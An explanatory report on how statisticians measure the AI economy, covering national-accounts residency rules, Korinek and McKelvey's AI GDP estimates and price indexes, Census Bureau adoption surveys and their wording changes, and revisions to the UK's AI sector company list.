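The ONS plan for an AI thematic (satellite) account, last revised on 21 September 2026, contains no estimate of AI's size. It explains why ONS treats certain product categories as relevant to AI. *Data centres and the UK National Accounts* (ONS, 2026), in the same series, covers where data centres appear in the accounts.

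The ONS groups the difficulties into problems of concept, definition, data, residency and economic ownership. The last two are specific to national accounting, and they matter more for AI than for most industries because software and research cross borders easily.

A country's GDP covers production by businesses resident there, whoever owns them. This rule is harder to apply when AI work spans several countries. If an engineer at the London subsidiary of a Californian company improves a model that runs on servers in Ireland for a customer in Spain, the engineer's work belongs in British GDP and the computing in Irish GDP. The customer's fee could be recorded in Britain, Ireland or neither, depending on which company in the group sends the bill.

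National accounts assign an asset to the country of its economic owner, who takes the risks and gets the rewards of using it and need not be the legal owner. Suppose a British laboratory spends £1 billion developing a model for its American parent. If the parent is the economic owner, Britain has exported £1 billion of research, and the model's later earnings belong in American GDP. If the laboratory is the economic owner, Britain has invested £1 billion, and any licence fees in later years are British output. British GDP is the same in the first year in both cases, but could differ by hundreds of millions of pounds a year after that.

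Multinational groups can also move ownership of assets between countries. Ireland's GDP rose by about a quarter in 2015, mainly because multinationals had moved assets there, including a lot of intellectual property. An AI account for a country with a few large foreign-owned laboratories could jump in the same way. Coyle and Poquiz also list tracking cross-border inputs among the main gaps in measuring AI, along with changes in quality and in how businesses work.

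### The American figures that have not appeared

By late November, BEA had not released the experimental figures that Arora promised on 15 June 2026, either as "AI" or as "super intelligence" figures.

Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes a near-term index of AI use that combines surveys with data from AI providers, and a later reform of the national accounts to identify AI capital and services separately. Until BEA publishes a US total, the most detailed attempt at one comes from two economists outside the statistics agencies.

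### An AI economy of $250 billion

Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate in *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada working paper, that "AI GDP" in the United States grew by about 145% a year, from $42 billion in 2023 to about $250 billion in 2025. The 2025 figure is a little under 1% of American GDP and, they note, about the same as the revenue of the country's passenger airlines.

Korinek and McKelvey estimate the value of AI computing from the electricity that AI data centres use, rather than from company lists or industry codes. For a given mix of chips, the amount of computing is roughly proportional to the power supply. They use the specifications of each type of chip to work out how many hours the chips ran, then multiply those hours by the price of renting that type of chip, which gives $219 billion of computing in 2025.

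They then assume that half of the computing went into training models and other research, and half into inference, running finished models for users. They count the $110 billion of research computing as investment. For inference, they assume that companies charge one and a half times what the computing costs, which gives $164 billion. They subtract $12 billion for electricity and $11 billion for labour from the $274 billion total.

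Subtracting labour is unusual, since GVA includes wages, which make up £900,000 of Slatecheck's £1.2 million. Korinek and McKelvey subtract them because they treat AI as an island that imports electricity and human work from the mainland, and measure what the island adds. By that rule, Slatecheck's contribution would be only £300,000. The choice hardly changes the total for the whole AI economy yet, since adding labour back would bring it to $262 billion.

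The split between training and inference also has little effect on the total. If inference took 60% of the computing instead of 50%, the same method would give about $259 billion. Rental prices matter much more, because every part of the estimate except electricity and data centre staff is a multiple of them. Korinek and McKelvey use the lowest contract rate available for each chip and hold it constant. If the true average were 20% higher, AI GDP would be a little over $300 billion.

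The figure of roughly $250 billion only partly measures AI bought and sold in the market, although *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026), from the economics blog Conversable Economist, describes it that way and therefore as clearly part of GDP. Large companies do much of their computing on their own chips, for which no rent changes hands. The $164 billion of services is calculated as a multiple of computing costs, not from what customers paid, so it includes the free versions of chatbots. Korinek and McKelvey see this as an advantage, since a measure based on revenue would leave out free use. The $250 billion therefore isn't the AI portion of official GDP, which would have to come from a satellite account.

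### Growth of 2,600% a year

Korinek and McKelvey also estimate that AI GDP grew by about 2,600% a year in 2024 and 2025 after adjusting for quality. Nearly all of the difference between 145% and 2,600% comes from price indexes, mainly the one for inference.

Statisticians use a price index, or deflator, to separate a rise in spending into higher prices and larger quantities. If spending on bread rises by 10% and bread costs 10% more, people are buying the same amount. The price per unit of AI is falling, so the quantity grows faster than the spending.

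Korinek and McKelvey built their index with data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models from many companies. The data give the lowest price each week in each tier of models, with tiers based on scores on standard tests. They compared prices in each month with those in the next and linked the changes together. A new tier enters the index only in the month after its first model appears, so the launch of an expensive new model doesn't count as a price rise.

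On this measure, the price of a token, the word fragment that providers charge for, fell by about 97% a year for models of the same quality. But each year's models also write answers about 2.2 times as long as the previous year's. Suppose a company paid $1,000 for a batch of work in 2024. A year later, the same number of tokens would cost about $29, but the same work would cost about $63 because the answers would be longer. The cost of the work would therefore have fallen by 94%, or a factor of 16.

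Spending on inference grew to about 2.45 times its previous level each year, and 2.45 times 16 is about 39. So the quantity of inference, adjusted for quality, multiplied by 39 in a year. The result depends almost entirely on the assumed fall in price:

| Assumed yearly fall in the price of inference | Growth in quality-adjusted inference |
|---|---|
| None | 145% |
| 30% | 250% |
| 75% | 880% |
| 94% | about 3,800% |

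Korinek and McKelvey note that statistics agencies treat price falls of 20–30% a year as exceptional, even for semiconductors. Their own deflator for research computing falls by about two thirds a year. That is slower than for the rest of AI output, so AI output as a whole grows by less than 3,800%.

The 94% probably overstates what customers gained. The index follows the cheapest model in each tier, so it falls when someone releases a cheap model with good test scores, even if few customers switch to it. Two models with the same scores may also differ a lot in how useful they are at work. Korinek and McKelvey accept that the link between test scores and economic value is uncertain, and that people often use powerful models for simple tasks. They also combine an index of selling prices with spending based on computing costs, which works only if providers' profit margins stayed about the same.

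The price of using AI models has fallen very fast, but Carollo and colleagues found that demand from data centres has recently pushed up the prices of inputs such as memory chips. A satellite account adjusted for prices would therefore need a falling index for the use of models and a rising one for some of the equipment they run on.

### Should a measure of size include real growth?

Applying the 2,600% growth rate to the 2023 figure gives "real" AI GDP of $31.2 trillion in 2025, measured in 2023 dollars, which is more than the whole American economy produced in 2023 (about $28 trillion). Korinek and McKelvey's calculation is correct, but $31.2 trillion is not a sensible measure of size because it values 2025 AI output at 2023 prices. Customers would have bought only a tiny fraction of that output at those prices.

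The measured size of the sector depends on the base year. In 2025 prices, AI GDP was $250 billion in 2025 and only about $340 million in 2023, compared with $42 billion for 2023 in that year's own prices. Changing the base year leaves the growth rate the same but changes the levels by a factor of about 125. A series like this can therefore be used to measure how fast output grew, but not how large the sector is.

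Current dollars are the right measure of the AI sector's size. They show how much of the economy's income and spending goes to AI, and they allow comparison with airlines or with GDP. Semiconductors are a precedent. Their quality-adjusted output grew enormously for decades, but their share of GDP stayed modest because each generation offered the same performance at a much lower price.

The quality-adjusted figure is still useful for tracking how much AI work the country can produce. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that if all the improvement had passed into final products, real GDP growth would have been about 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. They treat this as an upper limit, and don't believe that it happened or that official GDP is badly wrong today. They take seriously earlier research on computers and the internet, which found that errors of this kind were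 real but small. They worry instead about the future. Better chips made human workers more productive, but AI may come to replace them, and then the gains would no longer be limited by how much people can do.

If AI's main competitor became a human worker instead of last year's model, the price of AI might stop falling so fast. Growth in AI capacity would then show up in ordinary GDP, possibly suddenly. The policy brief *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) therefore urges statistics agencies to start on AI satellite accounts now.

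### AI's share of American growth

Estimates of AI's contribution to growth have attracted more attention than estimates of the AI sector's size. One example is PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026), although the article says only that AI-related developments "could be" driving about a third of growth.

The national accounts have no line for AI, so any figure for its contribution to GDP growth depends on which kinds of spending the analyst includes. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026), a note by Federal Reserve staff, adds up the contributions of software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment, then adjusts for imports and exports. Each item's contribution is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate. If computer equipment made up 1% of GDP and grew by 40%, it would contribute 0.4 percentage points.

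Soto and colleagues found that these items contributed meaningfully to growth from the start of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, with software and computer equipment contributing most. But these categories also include payroll software and ordinary office computers. One way to exclude such spending is to extend the pre-2023 trend and count only spending above it as AI, though they warn that this method becomes less reliable as other changes affect the trend.

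Adjusting for imports can change the result substantially, because buying a foreign chip doesn't raise GDP by itself. Soto and colleagues found that imports offset much of the investment in quarters when computer imports rose sharply, and that the net contribution varied considerably from quarter to quarter.

Reasonable answers can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose that AI-related spending in a $30 trillion economy rises by $150 billion in a year, with $100 billion more going to servers, $20 billion more to data centre buildings and $30 billion more to domestically written software. Foreign factories made $80 billion of the servers. Suppose also that without AI, businesses would have used some of the same workers and money to produce $40 billion of other things.

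| Question | Amount | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| How much did AI-related spending rise? | $150 billion | 0.50% |
| How much did that spending add to domestic production? | $70 billion | 0.23% |
| How much larger was GDP than it would have been without AI? | $30 billion | 0.10% |

If the economy grew by 2.2% that year, an analyst could correctly say that AI accounted for 23% of growth before subtracting imports, 11% after subtracting them, or 5% when compared with an economy without AI. Soto and colleagues' net figure subtracts imports. This requires official data and some assumptions about which imports are for AI. Estimating what would have happened without AI requires an economic model, because nobody can observe what the builders and investors would otherwise have done.

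AI's share of GDP growth also depends on how fast the rest of the economy grows. American GDP grew at an annual rate of 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3% in the third, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). If AI had contributed 0.7 percentage points in both quarters, its share of growth would have fallen from about a third to about a sixth.

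A share of growth is also easy to mistake for a share of the economy, which would be a much larger amount. When GDP grows at an annual rate of 2.2%, it increases by about 0.55% in a quarter, so a third of that growth is less than 0.2% of GDP.

All three calculations in the table cover the building and selling of AI, not whether customers became more productive by using it. BEA economists have begun to study that question separately in *Early Estimates of AI's Economic Impact*.

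## Surveys of how many businesses use AI

Business surveys cover the adopters that company lists leave out, but Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) note in *Firm Data on AI* that the use rates in recent studies differ by more than a factor of ten. The rate depends on which businesses a survey asks, who replies for each one, how the question is worded, what period it covers and how the statisticians weight the replies.

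### How the Census Bureau calculates its rate

The U.S. Census Bureau runs the Business Trends and Outlook Survey every two weeks. It covers American businesses that have employees, but leaves out farms, religious organisations and government bodies. According to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), businesses fill in an online form of 24 questions, and replying is voluntary. Only about 10% replied in the winter of 2025–26.

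The Bureau weights the replies to make up for businesses that don't answer. Suppose it writes to 300 small businesses and 100 larger ones, and gets replies from 30 small and 20 larger ones. Each reply from a small business then counts as ten, and each reply from a larger one counts as five. If 6 of the small businesses and 8 of the larger ones use AI, the weighted rate is 25% (60 plus 40, out of 400). A simple count of the replies would give 28%.

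The real weights adjust for a business's state, industry and size, but not for its owner's interest in AI. Suppose 200 out of 1,000 businesses use AI. If 12% of the users reply but only 9.5% of the others, the Bureau gets 24 replies from users and 76 from the rest, so it estimates the rate at 24% instead of 20%. This bias is probably smaller in a general business survey than in one only about AI.

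The person who answers the survey may not know whether the company uses AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note (Allen, 2026), reports that 10–11% of respondents answered "do not know" in late 2025. These answers lower the reported rate of AI use, because the Bureau divides the yes answers by all the answers. For the two weeks to 4 October 2026, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses said yes and 63.0% said no, which leaves about 9% who presumably didn't know. Leaving them out would raise the rate to about 30%.

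The Census Bureau surveys a different panel of businesses every two weeks, so small changes between surveys mean little. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* gives the Bureau's national rate as 18.9% for the two weeks to 25 January 2026 and 17.5% for the following two weeks. AI use probably did not fall, because the panel that reported 17.5% had reported 17.3% twelve weeks earlier, when the Bureau last surveyed it. Willison avoids this problem by averaging six consecutive surveys, so that each panel counts once.

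Readers can also misread the dates. The U.S. Census Bureau gave a rate of 19.8% for the start of May 2026, but that figure came from replies collected up to 3 May that described the two weeks to 19 April. The rate for the two weeks to 3 May was 19.5%.

Surveys that ask only about the past two weeks miss some occasional users. Suppose that 15 of 100 firms use AI every day and another 20 use it one day a month. A survey about the past year would count all 35 firms, or 35%, while one about the past two weeks would count the 15 daily users and about 9 of the others, or 24%.

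### Two changes of wording

When the Bureau added AI to the survey in September 2023, it asked whether a business had used AI in the last two weeks "in producing goods or services". From 17 November 2025 it asked about use "in any of its business functions". From 19 October 2026 it had to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence or SI" and add a reminder of the old name.

| Period | Wording | Use rate |
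|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | AI, in producing goods or services | 3.7% |
| Autumn 2025, before the change | AI, in producing goods or services | about 10% |
| Two weeks to 16 November 2025 | AI, in any business function | 17.3% |
| Two weeks to 4 October 2026 | AI, in any business function | 24.6% |
| Two weeks to 18 October 2026 | SI, in any business function | 24.2% |
| Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | SI, in any business function | 25.0% |

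The first two rates come from Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, and the others from Kent Applied's table.

The share of businesses using AI rose by about seven percentage points in November 2025, almost entirely because of the survey's new wording. The federal shutdown had stopped the survey for six weeks, so some real growth went unmeasured. But the rate under the old wording had risen by only 3.9 percentage points in the year to September 2025, and growth at that speed would have added about half a point during the gap.

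A furniture factory whose sales manager drafts emails with a chatbot would probably have answered no under the old wording, because the chatbot doesn't make furniture, but should answer yes under the new one. Manufacturers seem to have reasoned this way. Allen found that their rate rose by 159% between the two versions, from roughly 5% to 12%, while the rate for professional services such as law and accounting rose by 47%. A law firm that drafts documents with AI was already using it to produce its service, so it could answer yes under the old wording.

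Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* argues that the old question was confusing, since a software company doesn't think of itself as producing "goods", and that it left out departments such as finance and customer service. Ramp handles payments for businesses and promotes its own AI index, so it had an interest in making this argument, but the jump in the rate under the new wording suggests that it was right about the other departments. The old rate was still a fair measure of a narrower kind of use. The Bureau had wanted to record significant use of AI, and the new wording makes it easier for trivial use to count.

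The switch to "Super Intelligence" has had no visible effect so far. The rate fell by 0.4 points and then rose by 0.8, and it had often moved that much between panels before. But the Bureau also changed the examples in the question from technologies, such as machine learning and voice recognition, to uses, such as forecasting, pricing and coding. A hotel that sets its room prices with software might now say yes, while another business might say no because it doesn't consider its chatbot "Super Intelligence". These effects could partly cancel out, and two surveys are too few to tell.

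### What the businesses do with AI

Between 17 November 2025 and 8 February 2026, the Bureau put a longer set of questions to all six panels, and about 117,000 businesses replied. It published the results on 23 April 2026. The rates quoted earlier, 18% of firms and 32% after weighting by employees, come from the working paper on these results, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*.

Most firms that use AI use it in only a few areas. The Bureau asked about 15 business functions, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 57% of users had AI in three or fewer. The most common were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Tabarrok adds that 64% of users had changed nothing about the business to use AI, 15% had trained existing staff, and just over 1% had hired anyone with AI skills. Over the previous six months, 95.7% of firms reported no change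 in total employment because of AI, 2.3% reported an increase and 2.0% a decrease.

Some published percentages look contradictory because they have different denominators. Tabarrok reports that AI supplemented or enhanced employees' existing work at 44% of the firms that use it. A poster by the working paper's authors puts the share at 91%. Both figures could be right if the poster leaves out firms that reported no effect on tasks, which would be about half of the firms that use AI.

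### Counting firms and counting workers

Suppose a country has 100 firms. Ninety of them have 5 staff each, nine have 50 staff each, and one has 5,000.

| Size of firm | Firms | Firms using AI | Workers | Workers in firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 staff | 90 | 9 | 450 | 45 |
| 50 staff | 9 | 3 | 450 | 150 |
| 5,000 staff | 1 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Total | 100 | 13 | 5,900 | 5,195 |

Only 13% of firms use AI, but 88% of workers are at a firm that does. Both figures are correct, but the 88% depends almost entirely on one reply. If the person who answered for the largest firm had said no, the share of firms using AI would have fallen from 13% to 12%, and the share of workers at such firms from 88% to 3%.

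Neither figure measures the share of workers who use AI themselves. If one in five workers at each of the 13 firms used it, that would be 1,039 of the 5,900 workers, or 18%.

The United States has a similar but less extreme split between small and large firms. Allen reports that firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms and employ 27% of workers, while firms with 250 or more make up 0.9% and employ 56%. Weighting by employees therefore raises the measured rate of AI use substantially when big firms use AI more. In an earlier Census survey that Brookings cites, fewer than 6% of firms used AI in 2018, but the rate was 18% when weighted by employment.

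Size now makes little difference among smaller firms. In the autumn of 2026, AI use averaged 23.3% among firms with one to four employees and 22.1% among those with 10 to 19, compared with 40.7% among those with 250 or more. The rate for firms is more useful to a company selling software to small businesses, because each firm is a possible customer. A ministry planning training for workers would learn more from the weighted rate, and even more from asking the workers.

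### Why other surveys find much higher rates

Yotzov and colleagues worked with central banks to survey senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. They found that 69% of firms used AI. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports that the share of businesses using AI ranged from 59% in Australia to 78% in the United States. But Allen explains that the American figure is weighted by employment, meaning that firms using AI employ 78% of workers.

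Allen also describes the Real-Time Population Survey, which surveys individuals instead of firms. Eurostat's *Digitalisation in Europe* (2026) reports that 20% of EU businesses used AI in 2025. Benaich's *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) compares the Census figures with Ramp's payment data and a survey by the consultancy McKinsey.

| Source and date | What counts as use | Whom it covers | Weighting | Result |
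|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kent Applied, from Census data, November 2026 | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | US businesses with employees | Each firm counts once | 25.0% |
| Yotzov and colleagues, November 2025 to January 2026 | The firm currently uses AI, for example to generate text | Executives in four countries | By employment in the US figure | 69% (US 78%) |
| Allen, from the population survey, November 2025 | The respondent uses generative AI at work | US workers | Each worker counts once | 41% |
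| Eurostat, 2025 | The firm uses at least one AI technology from a list | EU businesses with ten or more staff | Each firm counts once | 20% |
| Benaich, from Ramp data, September 2026 | The firm paid for an AI product that month | More than 85,000 US businesses in Ramp's data | Each firm counts once | 55.9% |
| Benaich, from McKinsey's survey, May to June 2026 | The organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | 1,719 respondents in 97 countries | By each country's share of world GDP | Nearly 90% |

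The Census Bureau's 18% and the executives' 78% are estimates for the same country at nearly the same time. Allen thinks differences in sampling and weighting probably explain a considerable share of the gap. The Census supplement, published three weeks after Allen's note, shows that weighting by employees raises the Census rate from 18% to 32%, which closes 14 points of the 60-point gap, or less than a quarter.

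The rest must come from who answers, what they are asked and which firms agree to take part. A chief executive may know about projects that a bookkeeper filling in a Census form has never heard of, and Yotzov and colleagues consider senior executives the best source on their own firms. But executives may also feel pressure to report that their company uses AI, as Allen points out. An executive might say yes just because they use a chatbot, while a Census respondent might think the Bureau is asking only about more substantial uses. It is hard to say how much each of these matters, because no survey has asked both groups the same question. The 78% is best treated, as Allen does, as an upper limit on how many workers have access to AI at work.

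Payment data don't depend on who answers a survey, but they miss free chatbots and AI that comes with other software, and they count a company that forgot to cancel a subscription as a user. Ramp's customers are also not a random sample of American businesses. The FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describes the result as more than half of "all businesses", but the figure covers only businesses in Ramp's data. McKinsey's respondents are even less typical, since 36% of them work for organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue.

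A broader definition of AI also raises the rate. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports that 42% of small and medium-sized EU companies in a Eurobarometer survey used "AI and algorithmic management". Algorithmic management covers digital systems that help managers with tasks, schedules or staffing, and these only sometimes use AI, so a café that plans its shifts with an app might count. Some of the gap with Eurostat's 20% may be real growth, because the Eurostat figure is for 2025. In Finland, use rose by 17 percentage points in a year to reach 55% in spring 2026, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026).

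In Britain, interviewers for the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) telephoned 3,503 businesses between 7 January and 21 April 2026 and then held 50 longer interviews. The researchers had first tested that people understood the questions, and an interviewer can clear up misunderstandings, which an online form can't. But telephone interviews are expensive, and the sample is less than a fifth of the roughly 20,000 replies that the Census Bureau gets every two weeks. If the sample were random, a rate of 25% would have a margin of error of about 1.4 points for all 3,503 businesses, but about six points for a group of 200, such as those in one industry.

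### AI that nobody reports

Businesses often use AI without knowing it. A shop's email account probably filters spam with machine learning, and its bank may check card payments the same way. Software companies also add AI features to programs their customers already have, often at no extra charge. Asked whether the business uses AI, a shop owner who has never opened a chatbot would honestly answer no. If everyone counted these features, the rate would probably be close to 100% and would not be very useful, so a survey should ask about AI that someone in the business has deliberately chosen to use.

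Employees also use AI without telling their managers. The Census supplement gives some idea of how common this is, because it asked separately about AI use in business functions and by workers in their tasks. Workers used AI in 23% of firms (41% when weighted by employees), while 18% of firms reported using it in a business function. So at roughly one firm in twenty, and possibly more, the respondent knew that workers used AI but did not count it as use by the firm.

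These are only the cases that the respondent knew about. If a Slatecheck engineer secretly pastes customer emails into a personal chatbot account, the manager can't report it. Allen cites early workplace surveys that found a lot of this, but doubts that it still explains much of the difference between surveys, because so many executives now report that their firms use AI. That argument works for large companies, which have mostly said yes, but it is weaker for a firm of eight people, where one secret user would change the correct answer from no to yes.

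### Any use and intensive use

Surveys of how often people use AI find much less intensive use than the headline rates suggest. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, 35% had used it in the previous week, and only 12% had used it every day. Yotzov and colleagues found that more than two thirds of executives used AI themselves, for an average of 1.5 hours a week. About nine in ten said AI had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years.

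Firms can also use AI more intensively while the use rate stays the same. Suppose that 20 of 100 firms use AI in both 2025 and 2026, for 2 hours per worker a week in the first year and 10 hours in the second. The use rate would be 20% in both years, even though use per worker had grown fivefold. Conversely, if 20 more firms each bought one chatbot subscription, the rate would double with hardly any change in the amount of use.

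The UK survey covers how heavily businesses use AI in more detail than the regular Census questions do. It includes questions on the percentage of staff who use AI, how often they use it and how much the business spends on it, and the report has a chapter on "intensive adopters". The spending answers are probably the most reliable of the three, because managers can look them up, whereas they often guess the percentage of staff.

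### Usage data from AI providers

Companies such as OpenAI already measure how much each customer uses, because they charge for it. Brookings proposes combining these records with official surveys in a "Generative AI Intensity Index". Providers would count the tokens their models process, convert text, images and other output into a common unit, and report totals by industry and region without identifying customers. NIST would set the rules for counting. The surveys would add information that providers lack, such as how many businesses use no AI.

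The proposed index would fill a gap. Usage records show directly how intensively businesses use AI, are available quickly and take up none of the businesses' time. They also don't depend on managers knowing what their employees are doing. But the index would have several weaknesses.

The providers often don't know who the final user is. If an app company sells 400 law firms a program that summarises contracts, using a language model it rents, the provider sees one customer in the software industry. In the index, the law firms' AI use would be counted under software instead of law. To correct this, providers would need usage data from the app companies, which might not want to share it. Employees' personal accounts would also be hard to assign to an industry, and businesses that run freely available models on their own computers wouldn't appear. The index would also leave out AI that isn't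 generative, such as a bank's fraud-detection models.

Tokens are a poor measure of useful work. If 100 office workers each send a chatbot ten requests a day, at 1,000 tokens per request, they use a million tokens. A programmer whose AI agents work all night might use 50 million, as much as fifty such offices. An industry with a few such programmers would look as if everyone in it used AI heavily. Newer models also write much longer answers, as Korinek and McKelvey found. Unless the common unit corrected for this, the index could more than double in a year even if people did the same work with AI as before.

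Confidentiality is harder to protect than Brookings suggests. A few companies supply most of the generative AI in the United States, so even a total for one industry could tell each provider a lot about its rivals. Brookings proposes that providers combine their customers' figures before sharing them, which would protect the customers. Statisticians could then compare, for example, the finance industry's token use with the share of its firms that report using AI, but they couldn't check whether the firms that used the tokens were the ones that reported using AI.

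The Census Bureau could test the idea on a smaller scale by asking a few thousand of the businesses that already answer its survey for permission to get their usage records from their AI providers, under the confidentiality rules that protect its other data. The records would show how many businesses report not using AI while their staff use it through company accounts, and how much AI a business that reports using it typically uses. In the meantime, the Bureau could add a question about monthly AI spending to the survey.

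## Comparing totals between years and between countries

The U.S. Census Bureau's change of wording raised its AI use rate by about seven points on a known date, so readers can see where the jump came from. Changes to company lists are harder to see. British researchers revise their list for every edition, so the rise in AI revenue from £10.6 billion in 2022 to £23.9 billion in 2024 comes partly from companies selling more AI and partly from changes to the list.

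### Where the UK's growth came from

The UK government's 2024 study helps to separate growth at existing companies from changes in which companies are counted. It estimates that the AI revenue of the 2,116 companies that have stayed on the list since 2022 grew from £9.2 billion to £15.4 billion. Subtracting the first figure from the 2022 total gives the revenue of the companies that left the list, and subtracting the second from the 2024 total gives the revenue of those that joined.

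| Companies | Number | Revenue in 2022 | Revenue in 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the list in both years | 2,116 | £9.2bn | £15.4bn | +£6.2bn |
| On the 2022 list only | 1,054 | £1.4bn | – | −£1.4bn |
| On the 2024 list only | 3,746 | – | £8.5bn | +£8.5bn |
| Total | | £10.6bn | £23.9bn | +£13.3bn |

Companies present throughout account for £6.2 billion of the increase, or 47%. The other £7.1 billion is the net effect of companies joining and leaving.

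Most of the newcomers are not new companies. Registrations peaked in 2023 at about 650, so at most about 1,300 of the 3,746 newcomers can have registered in 2023 or 2024, and at least 2,400 existed before 2023. Some of these older companies will have started selling AI since then, some were probably selling it already but the first search missed them, and others changed little except the wording on their websites. The published figures don't show how many belong in each group.

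The 2023 list had 316 companies with headquarters abroad and the 2024 list has 936, an increase of 620. But the study found only 51 AI-related inward investment projects in 2024, and 251 in the six years from 2019. A foreign company can open a small British office without anyone recording an investment project, so the two counts needn't match. Still, most of the 620 additional companies were probably already in Britain when the 2023 list was made.

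A minister might announce that the sector has 58% more companies and 68% more revenue, but the two increases also came mostly from different firms. Between 2023 and 2024 the list gained 2,149 companies, of which 1,964 were micro businesses with fewer than ten staff. Over the same year a few hundred large companies added £9.0 billion of the £9.7 billion increase in revenue.

### How fast did the same companies grow?

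Revenue at the 2,116 continuing companies grew by about 67% in two years, or 29% a year. The whole sector grew by 125%, or 50% a year. The lower rate is a better guide to how fast AI companies were growing, but it is also biased, because it leaves out every company that failed or gave up on AI.

A fairer comparison follows all 3,170 companies on the 2022 list. The 1,054 that left had £1.4 billion of revenue between them. If they all stopped selling AI, the group's revenue rose 45%, from £10.6 billion to £15.4 billion. If they all kept the same revenue and merely dropped off the list, it rose 58%, to £16.8 billion. Revenue at the companies Britain counted in 2022 therefore probably grew by about 20% to 26% a year, roughly half the headline rate. This calculation has the opposite weakness, because it excludes start-ups, which matter in a young industry.

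In 2023 the study's researchers also picked 25 "strategic infrastructure providers", including Microsoft, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, to follow in later editions. In 2024 the group's estimated AI revenue in Britain rose by about 30% and its AI jobs by about 26%. That revenue growth is close to the 29% a year at the continuing companies, though the two groups probably overlap.

According to DSIT's 2023 edition, these 25 companies had 38% of the sector's revenue, or about £5.4 billion. Growth of 30% would have added £1.6 billion in 2024. The other £8.1 billion of that year's increase must have come from the rest of the list, whose revenue would have almost doubled. These companies, which have no frontier laboratory or global cloud business, would have grown about three times as fast as Google and OpenAI did in Britain. That seems unlikely unless much of the increase came from changes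 to the list.

### Relabelling

Diversified companies accounted for 96% of the increase in revenue in 2024. Over the two years, their revenue grew by more than the total increase, because revenue at dedicated companies fell.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue at diversified companies | £5.4bn | £9.7bn | £19.0bn |
| Estimated AI staff there | 23,700 | 34,300 | 55,500 |
| Revenue per AI worker | £228,000 | £283,000 | £342,000 |
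| Revenue at dedicated companies | £5.2bn | £4.5bn | £4.9bn |
| Staff there | 26,300 | 30,200 | 30,700 |
| Revenue per worker | £197,000 | £149,000 | £160,000 |

The number of dedicated companies rose from 1,909 to 3,292 over the same period, so their average revenue fell from £2.7 million to £1.5 million. A few firms may explain much of the early drop, since DSIT found that six of the 20 leading dedicated companies had lower revenue in 2023 than in 2022. Counting only companies whose main business is AI would show British AI revenue shrinking by 6% in two years, and by more after inflation.

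AI revenue at diversified companies grew about 3.5-fold in two years, as the estimated number of AI staff grew 2.3-fold and revenue per AI worker rose by half. Under the staff rule, the rise in revenue per AI worker is weak evidence about AI. It probably happened because companies with high revenue per employee joined the list. If revenue per AI worker had stayed at £228,000, diversified companies would have had £12.7 billion of AI revenue in 2024 instead of £19.0 billion, and the sector would have grown by 66% in two years instead of 125%.

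The staff numbers are also open to doubt, since the researchers concede that some of the growth is relabelling. A consultancy might have 2,000 employees and £300 million of revenue. In the first year, 60 employees describe themselves as AI specialists, so the staff rule gives the firm £9 million of AI revenue. In the second year, the firm changes the job title of 140 data analysts to "AI consultant", so the web search finds 200 AI staff and AI revenue rises to £30 million. The firm's total revenue, its customers and perhaps the work it does are the same as before.

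A company can also join the list by relabeling its existing work as AI, as some of the 165 large firms that joined in 2024 seem to have done. Of those firms, 126 were in information technology and professional services, where AI is hardest to distinguish from ordinary analytics.

Because of relabelling, the same study could give a government a reasonable estimate of the AI sector's size but a poor estimate of its growth. A firm that detected fraud with machine learning in 2022 and called it "advanced analytics" should have been on the first list. If it adopts the word AI and joins the list in 2024, the 2024 total becomes more accurate, but the comparison overstates growth because the 2022 total was too low.

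Nobody has published an estimate of how much of the increase is relabelling. If it made up a quarter of the newcomers' revenue and a quarter of the growth at continuing companies (both shares are invented for illustration), removing it would cut the 2024 total to about £20.2 billion and the two-year growth to 91%. The researchers have each diversified company's total revenue as well as its AI share, so for the continuing companies they could report how much of the £6.2 billion came from the companies growing and how much from a larger share of their business counting as AI. It would be worth calling any company whose AI revenue tripled while its total sales and staff numbers stayed flat.

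### Are the yearly figures comparable?

DSIT described the headline figures for 2023 as "entirely comparable" with those for 2022. The 2024 edition is a little more cautious and says headline estimates "can be considered comparable". Both give the same reason: the researchers used the same approach to find companies and estimate their revenue, jobs and GVA, and the changes affected only the detailed breakdowns by type of AI.

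For 2023 the researchers split the label for strategy, consultancy and training into two, which changed the number of companies under each label but not the number on the list. In 2024 they kept the old labels alongside the new ones so that people could follow them over time.

The stricter criteria for 2024 should have made the list shorter, while the extra web text and the new category for data centres should have made it longer. The researchers give no figures for any of these effects, and there is no particular reason to expect them to cancel out.

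When a method changes, statisticians normally measure one year both ways. Suppose the researchers applied the 2024 method to 2023 and got £18 billion instead of £14.2 billion. Growth in 2024 would then be 33% instead of 68%, and they could raise the 2022 figure in the same proportion, to about £13.4 billion, to keep the series consistent. Old versions of websites are harder to collect than current ones, but a sample of a few hundred companies would show whether the change of method has a large effect.

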